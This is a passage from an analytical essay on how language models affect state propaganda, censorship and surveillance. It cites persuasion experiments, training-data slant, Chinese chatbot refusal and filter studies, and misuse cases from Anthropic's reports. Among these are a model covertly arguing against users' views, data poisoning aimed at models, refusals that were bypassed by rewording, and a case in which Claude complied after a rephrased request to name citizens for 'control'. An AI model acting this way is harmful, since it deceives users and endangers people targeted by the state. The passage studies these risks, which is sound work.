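Models are now also more persuasive than very skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The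 AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI was more persuasive because it provided more information in the same time. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. More text can therefore help persuade someone in a conversation, because they are already paying attention, even where more posts would be useless.

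Using a model also saves the most money in conversation. Suppose a propaganda office wanted one 14-minute conversation, the typical length in this study, with each of the 617.6 million internet users in King and colleagues' estimate for China. Officials paid five dollars an hour would need 144 million hours, at a cost of $720 million. A model writing six replies of 294 words each would cost about $1.5 million at one dollar per million tokens, excluding the cost of reading what people wrote, but the office would still have to get all those people to talk to it about politics.

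### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not set out to discuss politics. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In one group, the assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

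The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet arguments would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation would shift it by 21 points.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. But low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Assignment to the persuasive assistant raised the share of people who saw its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold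 gap, and the strength of the message accounts for a factor of about five.

The message was weaker partly because it was short. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among users who had given the assistant a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who received the message was 0.14, though Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

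Users also became slightly more suspicious of the persuasive assistant and less willing to keep using it. This would matter less to a government that blocks foreign assistants than to a company with competitors, but users can still avoid discussing politics with the assistant.

### Do the results transfer to censored states?

No published experiment appears to have tested AI-written political propaganda on people in China, Russia or another autocracy. In the closest study, *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Many Chinese people distrust such food, and some believe it is an American plot. Average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale after the conversation. Tailoring the conversation to each person added about 0.2 points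 when the model was given both their demographics and their view of the risks, but had no clear effect when it was given only one of these.

This is a large change, but everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot about the food, so their answers can be compared only with their own earlier ones. Some may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted, and the sample was young, urban and highly educated. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that Chinese citizens respond to a chatbot's arguments much as Britons do, at least on a subject where disagreeing with the chatbot carries no political risk.

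The most important difference between the experiments and ordinary life is probably that participants were paid. In the British experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, whereas most official posts in China have to compete for attention with everything else on a phone. A state could get round this by requiring people to chat with a model, much as many employers required staff to use the Xuexi Qiangguo study app. If the model answered each employee's doubts, these chats would be closer to the experiments than anything the app offered in 2019.

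Participants also often don't know who is trying to persuade them. The readers in Goldstein and colleagues' study learned only after the survey that the articles were propaganda. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the source makes people resist. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot that they believed came from either an American or a Chinese company. The supposedly Chinese chatbot was just as persuasive, although people trusted its intentions less at the start. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result when readers knew that AI had written a message.

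Neither label gave people much reason to suspect a motive. One of the two topics Liu and colleagues used was whether social media makes people stupid, and a Chinese company has no obvious interest in what Americans think about that. Warnings seem to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people before a conversation, and in one study also told them about the model's motives. They found that this helped protect people. Many citizens of censored states have had that kind of warning all their lives. But most viewers in Pan and colleagues' Chinese experiment recognised state television and changed their minds anyway. Knowing the source probably weakens persuasion most when the government is praising itself, and least when it is explaining a policy that people have no strong views on.

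The claims in the experiments were also often new to the participants. Few Americans had an opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a border wall, so a single article could easily give them one. Chinese citizens, by contrast, are already familiar with the Communist Party's case. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. A state that censors should therefore gain most from language models when it announces something new, such as a change in the pension age, and least when it repeats its usual themes.

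Censorship could make persuasion stronger. In a democracy, people who have just talked to a chatbot can look up opposing arguments, which may be one reason more than half the effect disappears within a month. The effect might last longer where censors have removed those arguments. There is little evidence for this yet, and the effect of the Douyin clips on Chinese viewers was gone within six months.

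Some invented figures show how quickly these differences add up. They start from Goldstein and colleagues' results and add one difficulty at a time.

| Invented case | Converts per 1,000, GPT-3 text | Converts per 1,000, human originals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads it and 24.4% already agree | 191 | 230 |
| Only 10% read it | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Knowing the source also halves the effect | 9.6 | 11.5 |
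| 70% already agree | 3.8 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the difference between the machine and the human writer is less than one person in 1,000. Raising readership from 10% to 20% would gain about four people in 1,000. The calculation leaves out any advantage from censorship, but that advantage would have to be very large to bring the total back near 191.

### Is there demand for more?

The best-known sceptical argument about AI and misinformation is that the supply of misinformation already exceeds demand. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that most people see little misinformation, and that the few who consume a lot seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, so more supply would not create more demand. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, because people who make misinformation could already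 write convincingly and often didn't bother. They expected personalisation to have little effect.

The later experiments support much of this. Personal information added less than half a point in Britain, and DC Weekly's articles became more numerous without becoming more persuasive. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 essay by Simon, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, which argues that chatbots may have few opportunities to persuade people in everyday use, and their field experiment supports this. The results on open conversation fit the sceptics' view less well, because they show that a model can do something that cheap articles could not. But demand matters here too, since those results apply outside experiments only if people want such conversations.

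Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the amount of text could matter, since a propagandist could publish many reworded versions of one article and spend the money saved on more believable websites and accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* adds that repetition makes claims seem truer, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. More repetition could help a foreign operation with no regular audience, but a state whose newspapers print the same script on the same day already has plenty of it.

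The sceptical argument also depends on people being able to choose among sources. A government that censors the news can remove the alternatives, so people who want any news have to take the official version. It still can't make people want news, as the students who ignored free access to foreign newspapers showed.

### When people start to expect fakes

Cheap machine-written text could affect propaganda by making people doubt everything they read, even if nobody believes the text. Filipe Campante and colleagues tested this with a German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). They made some readers aware of how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers trusted the news less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but visited its website about 2.5% more often in the following days. Five months later, they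 were more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues argue that a relatively reliable source becomes more valuable when other sources become less reliable.

Where the government allows no independent newspaper, worried readers might turn to state media, rely on people they know, or give up on news. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, describes a related experiment. Russians who had analysed news from the state channel Rossiya-1 or from RTVI, a more balanced alternative, became more critical of the authorities and more concerned about the war in Ukraine, and the dissatisfaction lasted for weeks. But in the final survey, 77 to 78% of them reported watching Rossiya-1, compared with 72% of the control group, perhaps because the exercise had made them more interested in news.

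Both experiments suggest that people can trust a source less and still use it as much or more. The spread of fakes could therefore increase state media's audience without making people more likely to believe what it says. The increase would probably be largest for practical matters, such as whether schools will open tomorrow or a city is going into lockdown. The government decides these things, so its announcement is the best evidence available. When convincing fakes are common, readers have more reason to check that announcement, but no more reason than before to believe the same outlet when it reports that the lockdown was a success.

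## When citizens ask a chatbot

Official posts have to compete for attention, but someone who asks a chatbot about a new pension law already wants an answer, and the reply addresses their particular question. The reply may also not look official, because it carries no ministry's name and the same chatbot may have helped with a recipe the day before. A state that can shape the answers therefore avoids much of the difficulty of getting people's attention and perhaps some of the difficulty of being believed.

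A government's propaganda and censorship can shape a chatbot's answers because developers train models on text from the web, which includes state media and lacks much of what censors have deleted. The government can also make rules for developers. They can comply by training the model further until it gives acceptable answers, or by adding filters, which are separate programs that block a question or remove an answer.

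### How many people ask about politics

More than 600 million people in China used language models in 2024, according to a figure cited in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). Russia's most popular assistant is Alice, made by the technology company Yandex. It has millions of users, according to *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion article by Samokhodskyi in the Kyiv Independent. Neither figure shows how many people ask about news or politics.

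American data give a rough idea of how rare such questions might be. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, in which 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. If each of China's 600 million users had one conversation a week and raised the broader set of subjects as often as Americans did, they would have about 1.8 billion such conversations a year. That is four times the 448 million posts that King and colleagues estimated officials were fabricating. At the rate for elections and voting alone, the total would be about 160 million. Chinese users may well ask about politics less often, but every one of these conversations has a reader, and many fabricated posts have none.

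People also get political content from chatbots when they aren't looking for an opinion. Waight and colleagues examined political requests in Chinese from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Half were for text for a school essay or a work task, 30% were for information or opinions, and 18% were for help with editing, translation or summaries. China blocks ChatGPT, so these users weren't typical Chinese citizens. But a student who has a chatbot write an essay on the National People's Congress will at least skim the chatbot's account of Chinese politics.

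### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues traced the influence of training text in six studies. They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of official text: the scripted articles from Chinese newspapers and 198,872 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo study app. They counted a match when two documents shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched.

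The share of matching documents was higher, between 3% and 24%, among those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Official wording had evidently spread across the rest of the Chinese web, so a developer who excluded government sites would still train on most of it.

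The matches with state media outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one, which is still high for a source whose purpose is to promote the government.

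Companies don't disclose what they train commercial models on, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised text from state media. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, so this is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though perhaps from pages that had copied state media.

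The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a freely downloadable model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained it further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, about 1.2% of the scripted articles in their collection, its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the training had done nothing, the figure would have been about 50%. The figure doesn't show how much more favourable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. The original model's answer to whether China was an autocracy was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democratic country.

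Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect than the scripts. The scripts therefore did more than teach the model to discuss Chinese politics in Chinese. Their influence also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the scripts.

It would take far more than 6,400 articles to have the same effect on a large commercial model. The scripts were added at the end of Llama 2's training, when new text tends to have more influence, and its training data included little other Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer Llama model, but they don't know how closely either experiment resembles how companies train their models.

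Censors also influence models by deleting text. A model that learns from text that has survived state censorship can become less likely to reflect the views that censors removed. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this "censorship bias" and report evidence of it in every model they tested.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media affect commercial models, the effect should be strongest when people ask in Chinese. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language the question had been asked in, and had nine research assistants choose the answer more favourable to the subject of the question. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time.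 For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider in more capable models. GPT-3.5's Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 73% of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in 84%. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping and the party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

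Besides state media, another possible cause is that people who write in Chinese like China more than people who write in English do, and a model would learn that too. The sixth study helps separate these causes because it covers 37 countries with different levels of press freedom, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the country's government in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern held when Waight and colleagues compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

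This makes patriotism a poor explanation, since people in countries with a free press presumably like their countries too. But the finding is only a correlation, and governments that control newspapers also frighten ordinary people out of criticising them online, so the slant could come as much from missing criticism as from official articles. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six together. They think the influence has so far been unintentional. Fortune (2026) likewise notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

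Most of these tests used models that are now old, so the researchers repeated several of them on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their companion page *Model Audit* reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* is a better test of such a model because it compares models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. The new tests exclude any question that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini. The results therefore cover only questions that the model answered in both languages.

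### Text that no person has to read

An article that nobody opens may still affect a chatbot's answers to many people if a developer's software collects it for training. The amount of text therefore matters here even if no one reads it.

Some propagandists already publish material to influence language models. Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, describes how the Pravda Network, a group of Russian websites, floods the web with false stories so that models will treat them as widely confirmed. This is called "LLM grooming". It can also work after training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the network designs its pages to rank highly in searches. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, found that people had systematically added links to these sites in Wikipedia articles.

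The effect of extra text should depend on how much other text exists in the language. Suppose a government publishes 100,000 machine-written articles of 1,000 tokens each, and developers collect them all. At the earlier price of one dollar per million tokens, the articles would cost about $100.

| Language | Documents before | State share before | State share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, as in CulturaX | 189 million | 1.64% | 1.69% |
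| Invented small language | 1 million | 1.64% | 10.6% |

The articles would barely change the state's share of Chinese text but would multiply its share of text in the small language by more than six. Waight and colleagues also expect state influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in training text and spoken mostly in one country. A small autocracy with its own language may therefore gain most, especially if its citizens rely on foreign chatbots that it can't regulate.

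China has less need to influence chatbots at home by adding scripts to the web, because it can give orders to the developers. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Scripts on the web could still influence the foreign models that Chinese speakers use abroad.

Publishing the articles doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. Developers remove duplicates, as the makers of CulturaX did, and try to exclude poor-quality pages. Removing duplicates should favour articles that a model has reworded over scripts that newspapers reprint word for word. However, Waight and colleagues think models learn most easily from text in which key ideas are phrased consistently, so a propagandist might do best to keep the slogans the same and vary the rest of the article. Developers can also correct a slant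 in later training, and a government would find out whether its articles had worked only when the next model came out.

Public money gives state media another advantage, because it usually lets them offer their articles for free. Many independent newspapers have put theirs behind paywalls or, like *The New York Times*, sued to keep AI companies from using them without payment. If developers can train on fewer independent articles, the state's share of the training data will rise even if it publishes nothing new.

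### China's rules for chatbots

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has regulated what chatbots may say. Pan and Xu describe the main rules, the Interim Measures, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal answers by screening them and retraining the model.

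CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had registered by November 2025. The regulator's teams also audited models for how often they gave "appropriate" responses to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

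Pan and Xu put 145 sensitive questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for most models. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

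Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false or misleading. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, on internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The mistake about Liu could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him, though censorship would be a likely reason for that lack of text. The answer about the internet seems much more likely to have been deliberate.

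Training text alone can't explain the refusals. If it did, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than whether the developer was Chinese. Weaker technology is also unlikely to explain them, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the group from before the rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and a single early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

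The questions were chosen because censors cared about them, so we can infer little about everyday use from the refusal rates. Chatbots also refuse some harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect this was because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao.

### Refusing to help people organise

Chatbots also draft letters and plan events, so a state can use them to limit what people do as well as what they know. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help expressing an opinion, and others for help organising people, for example to sign a petition. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, identical except for the place names and the word for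 the government.

| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it sent the user to official channels instead. The requests differed only in setting, so general caution can't explain the difference.

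The Chinese models also refused more often when the request involved organising other people. The refusal rate rose from 24% for expressing an opinion to 54% for organising when the request supported the government, and from 42% to 66% when it opposed the government. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found targeted collective action more than criticism. Even a pro-government rally shows people that they can gather a crowd.

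Yet the models were less selective than the theory of censorship predicts, since they refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government. They could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests, the three that never refused this task labelled criticism correctly 95% of the time. A plausible explanation is that companies have reason to be stricter than the state's own censors, because they risk punishment for allowing too much and probably lose little by refusing too much. The experiment can't separate this from the effects of training text or ordinary safety training.

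The results in Chinese matter more for Chinese citizens. In Chinese, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign settings was roughly 20 percentage points, about 42 points smaller than in English. The gap was smaller partly because the models often avoided the task without openly refusing. In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests redirected the user or gave heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. The effect of organising was about the same in both languages. Liu and colleagues treat the Chinese-language results as preliminary.

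American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, possibly because their developers worry about helping users do something dangerous, but the effect was much larger in Chinese models. The study did not establish that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. On a separate set of harmful requests, the extra political refusals in Chinese models were well within what chance could produce.

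### Filters that catch the answer too late

Training can't guarantee that a model will never say something forbidden, so Chinese companies also put filters around it. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues sent 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to five services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. They intercepted the traffic between the services and their own computer to see where the blocking happened. Some filters stopped the question before the model could answer, while others acted on web search results or on the answer itself.

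Filters were very consistent on questions but much less so on answers. An answer appears a few words at a time, and the service can't hold it back for long without annoying the user. In some cases the service sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before blocking it.

Users sometimes see this happen. When journalists at the German broadcaster DW questioned DeepSeek, it answered, then seconds later deleted the answer and replaced it with "Let's talk about something else." Samokhodskyi recorded something similar with Alice. It correctly stated that Russian forces were responsible for the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and then a refusal replaced the answer.

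In Samokhodskyi's test, Alice endorsed Kremlin claims about the war in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. The test covered only seven facts, so each figure probably means six out of seven. This shows that Alice can repeat the official line to Russian speakers, but the test is too small to establish how often it does.

Filters and search matter most for breaking news, because a model's training text doesn't cover this morning's events. China Media Project describes a local protest in China and how censors were removing posts about it from social media. By 5 August Weibo was blocking searches about the protest, and chatbots were becoming part of the same censorship system. If a chatbot can search only approved sources, a citizen who asks about a protest will get the official account or nothing, even if the model itself has no slant.

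### Chatbots as a leak in censorship

A model that has read much of the web can also tell people what censors have removed. A company can't search a trained model for every fact about Tiananmen and delete each one, the way a platform deletes posts. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword English requests that Chinese models had refused. The models then complied in 74.5% of cases, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

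Most people will never make that effort. The search could try up to 64 variations of each request, while an ordinary user might rephrase a question once and give up. This friction should deter people at least as well on chatbots as it does on foreign websites. The leak mainly helps people who already suspect an answer is missing.

Refusals might create that suspicion. Someone who sees a detailed answer vanish learns that the subject is sensitive and that the service had an answer. That could lead people to look for ways around the censorship, as the blocking of Instagram did. But users lose much less when an answer is deleted than they did when Instagram was blocked, and the deletion might frighten some of them instead. None of these studies measured what users did next.

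Companies can avoid the problem by making censorship less obvious. Pan and Xu point out that chatbots usually reply with something, such as an apology or a wrong answer, which is harder to recognise as censorship than a blocked page. The evasive answers that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese are hard to recognise for the same reason. But some answers repeat the official line so openly that they lose the advantage of not looking official. DW's journalists asked DeepSeek in Chinese about Taiwan's political parties, and it replied that the island was "an inseparable part of China". When Reporters Without Borders tested three chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Baidu's Ernie called investigations into China's internment camps "rumours" made up by hostile forces.

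Controlling a chatbot could also make it less useful, which would give people a reason to look for another. So far the loss of usefulness seems small. As early as 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* judged that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Most people want help with work, school or shopping, and they may rarely notice that the chatbot avoids politics. The restrictions are a bigger problem for lawyers, journalists and others whose work involves sensitive subjects. Users in China and Russia also have fewer alternatives, since China blocks ChatGPT and Western companies restrict their services in Russia.

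### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

Most of this evidence is about models' answers, and a slanted answer doesn't necessarily change the user's opinion. The closest test of slanted answers about a subject people are already discussing is a smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues. Before their main study of basic income, they paid American participants to talk with the assistant about social media. It gave some participants a balanced account of the benefits and harms, and presented social media more positively to others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the quiet arguments about basic income, and about half that of the openly persuasive conversation.

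A government whose chatbot slanted its answers about a new policy might hope for an effect of roughly that size among people who asked. The effect would probably be smaller for familiar subjects. Repetition may add little. In the main experiment, people whose usual conversations gave the assistant the most chances to argue received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

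No published experiment appears to have measured whether slanted chatbot answers change the political opinions of citizens in an autocracy. The study of Chinese attitudes to genetically modified food used open persuasion on a less political subject. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* mentions another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, in which Chinese government chatbots made people more willing to take part in public affairs online, which is quite different from making them approve of the government.

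However, censorship by chatbot can succeed without changing any opinions. Pan and Xu expect refusals and false answers to matter least to people who already know about a sensitive subject and are only testing the system, and more to people looking up an unfamiliar name. Someone who asks about Liu Xiaobo and reads that he was a Japanese scientist may think no better of the government, but will probably stop looking.

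## Reading instead of writing: cheaper monitoring and censorship

Officials have to find a post before they can delete or respond to it, and in China finding posts could take far more labour than writing them. Chinese commercial sites carried about 80 billion posts a year when King and colleagues studied them. If a person needed five seconds to judge each post, reading them all once would take 111 million hours, about seven times the 15 million hours needed to write all 448 million fabricated posts.

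At five dollars an hour, the readers would cost $556 million. At the price used earlier, one dollar per million tokens, a language model could read the same posts for about $5 million, or about $50 million if each post came with 600 tokens of instructions. The government never paid people to read everything, so it wouldn't save the whole difference. It would gain mostly by reading posts that nobody used to check.

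Chinese officials also paid others to do much of their reading of online posts, while no one has found evidence that the Zhanggong commenters were paid extra to write. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) traces the trade in "public opinion monitoring" to June 2007, when parents looking for missing children exposed slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province and online anger spread faster than officials could contain it. Within a year, state media, companies and universities were selling reports on what people were saying online. By 2013, one branch of the *People's Daily* expected to earn more than 100 million yuan (about $16 million) from this work, and 57% of the industry's clients were local governments.

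The volume of material to review seems to have been a bigger problem for censors than the skill needed to review it. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) writes that platforms such as WeChat and Weibo turned to AI because people could no longer review everything by hand. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked at 100 advertisements for content reviewers. Most asked for little more than a degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). But employers also wanted "political acumen", which is harder to find and to test.

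### From a post to a briefing

A language model can sort posts by subject, score how politically sensitive they are, summarise what people are saying and draft a report for the officials who decide what to do.

A leaked Chinese dataset gives a rare view of the sorting. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts its size at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. China Media Project examined a small part of it and found articles from 2024, each with the same instruction for a language model to sort it into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". The categories included culture and sport, but military news, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Social developments covered emergencies and disputes over people's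 livelihoods, the kind of news that had caused trouble in 2007.

The model labelled articles by subject, whether or not they were accurate or critical of the government, which isn't the same as censoring them. The priority categories included a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which suited the official message, as well as articles that have since disappeared from the web. The labels were also inconsistent, since stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two different categories. China Media Project could not confirm that the dataset was Baidu's or find out whether regulators had ordered the categories. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told Global Voices' readers that he expects a model trained on such instructions to make control much more efficient and finer-grained. His prediction is informed,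 but nobody has measured the improvement.

The later steps appear in the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. In one case, a user in China, probably a contractor with government clients, used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more articles a day. Claude scored each one for political sensitivity, replaced terms such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", and wrote briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended measures that only a state could carry out. One person could read 30 articles in a day, so the contractor probably saved more time on translating, rewriting and formatting than on reading.

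A city's cyber police unit used Claude in a similar way, to monitor public opinion, search a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on sensitive incidents. In a linked case, a police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring, coercive questioning or stopping them from taking complaints to higher authorities. Claude refused at first but complied after the student changed the request.

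### One office in place of many teams

The largest saving Anthropic reports was at a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit. It once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's case study describes one operator running four lines of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and compiled files on people's activities related to China, their scandals and any weaknesses officials could exploit. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

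Anthropic does not give staff numbers from before or after the change, or explain where the monthly total comes from. The total also does not measure quality. If one person produced 2,000 investigations in a 160-hour month, they would have less than five minutes for each, too little to catch many of the model's mistakes.

A unit linked to Iran's domestic security forces used Claude to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor from 155,216 tweets, according to Anthropic's case study. Anthropic's overview refers to "hundreds of thousands" of posts. At five seconds a tweet, one person could have read them all in a little over five weeks of full-time work, so the unit could have done this without a model. Anthropic doesn't compare the 39 accounts with those an analyst would have chosen, and some may have been obvious choices. The unit also claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians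 in a single year.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Claude mainly replaced engineers. The finished system uses other models that run on the agency's own computers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) makes a similar judgement about domestic repression in Iran. Lower costs could still affect many more people. An office that can afford only 50 investigations a month will investigate cardinals and well-known activists, but if it can afford thousands, it can also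 investigate people who merely attend the same church.

### What vendors claim

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell their systems to smaller companies. Baidu describes a process in which AI checks everything first and puts risky items in a separate queue, while people judge satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context. The reviewers' decisions then help train the software. Eefung, a smaller company, advertises a tool that it says makes analysts more than ten times as efficient at writing reports on public opinion.

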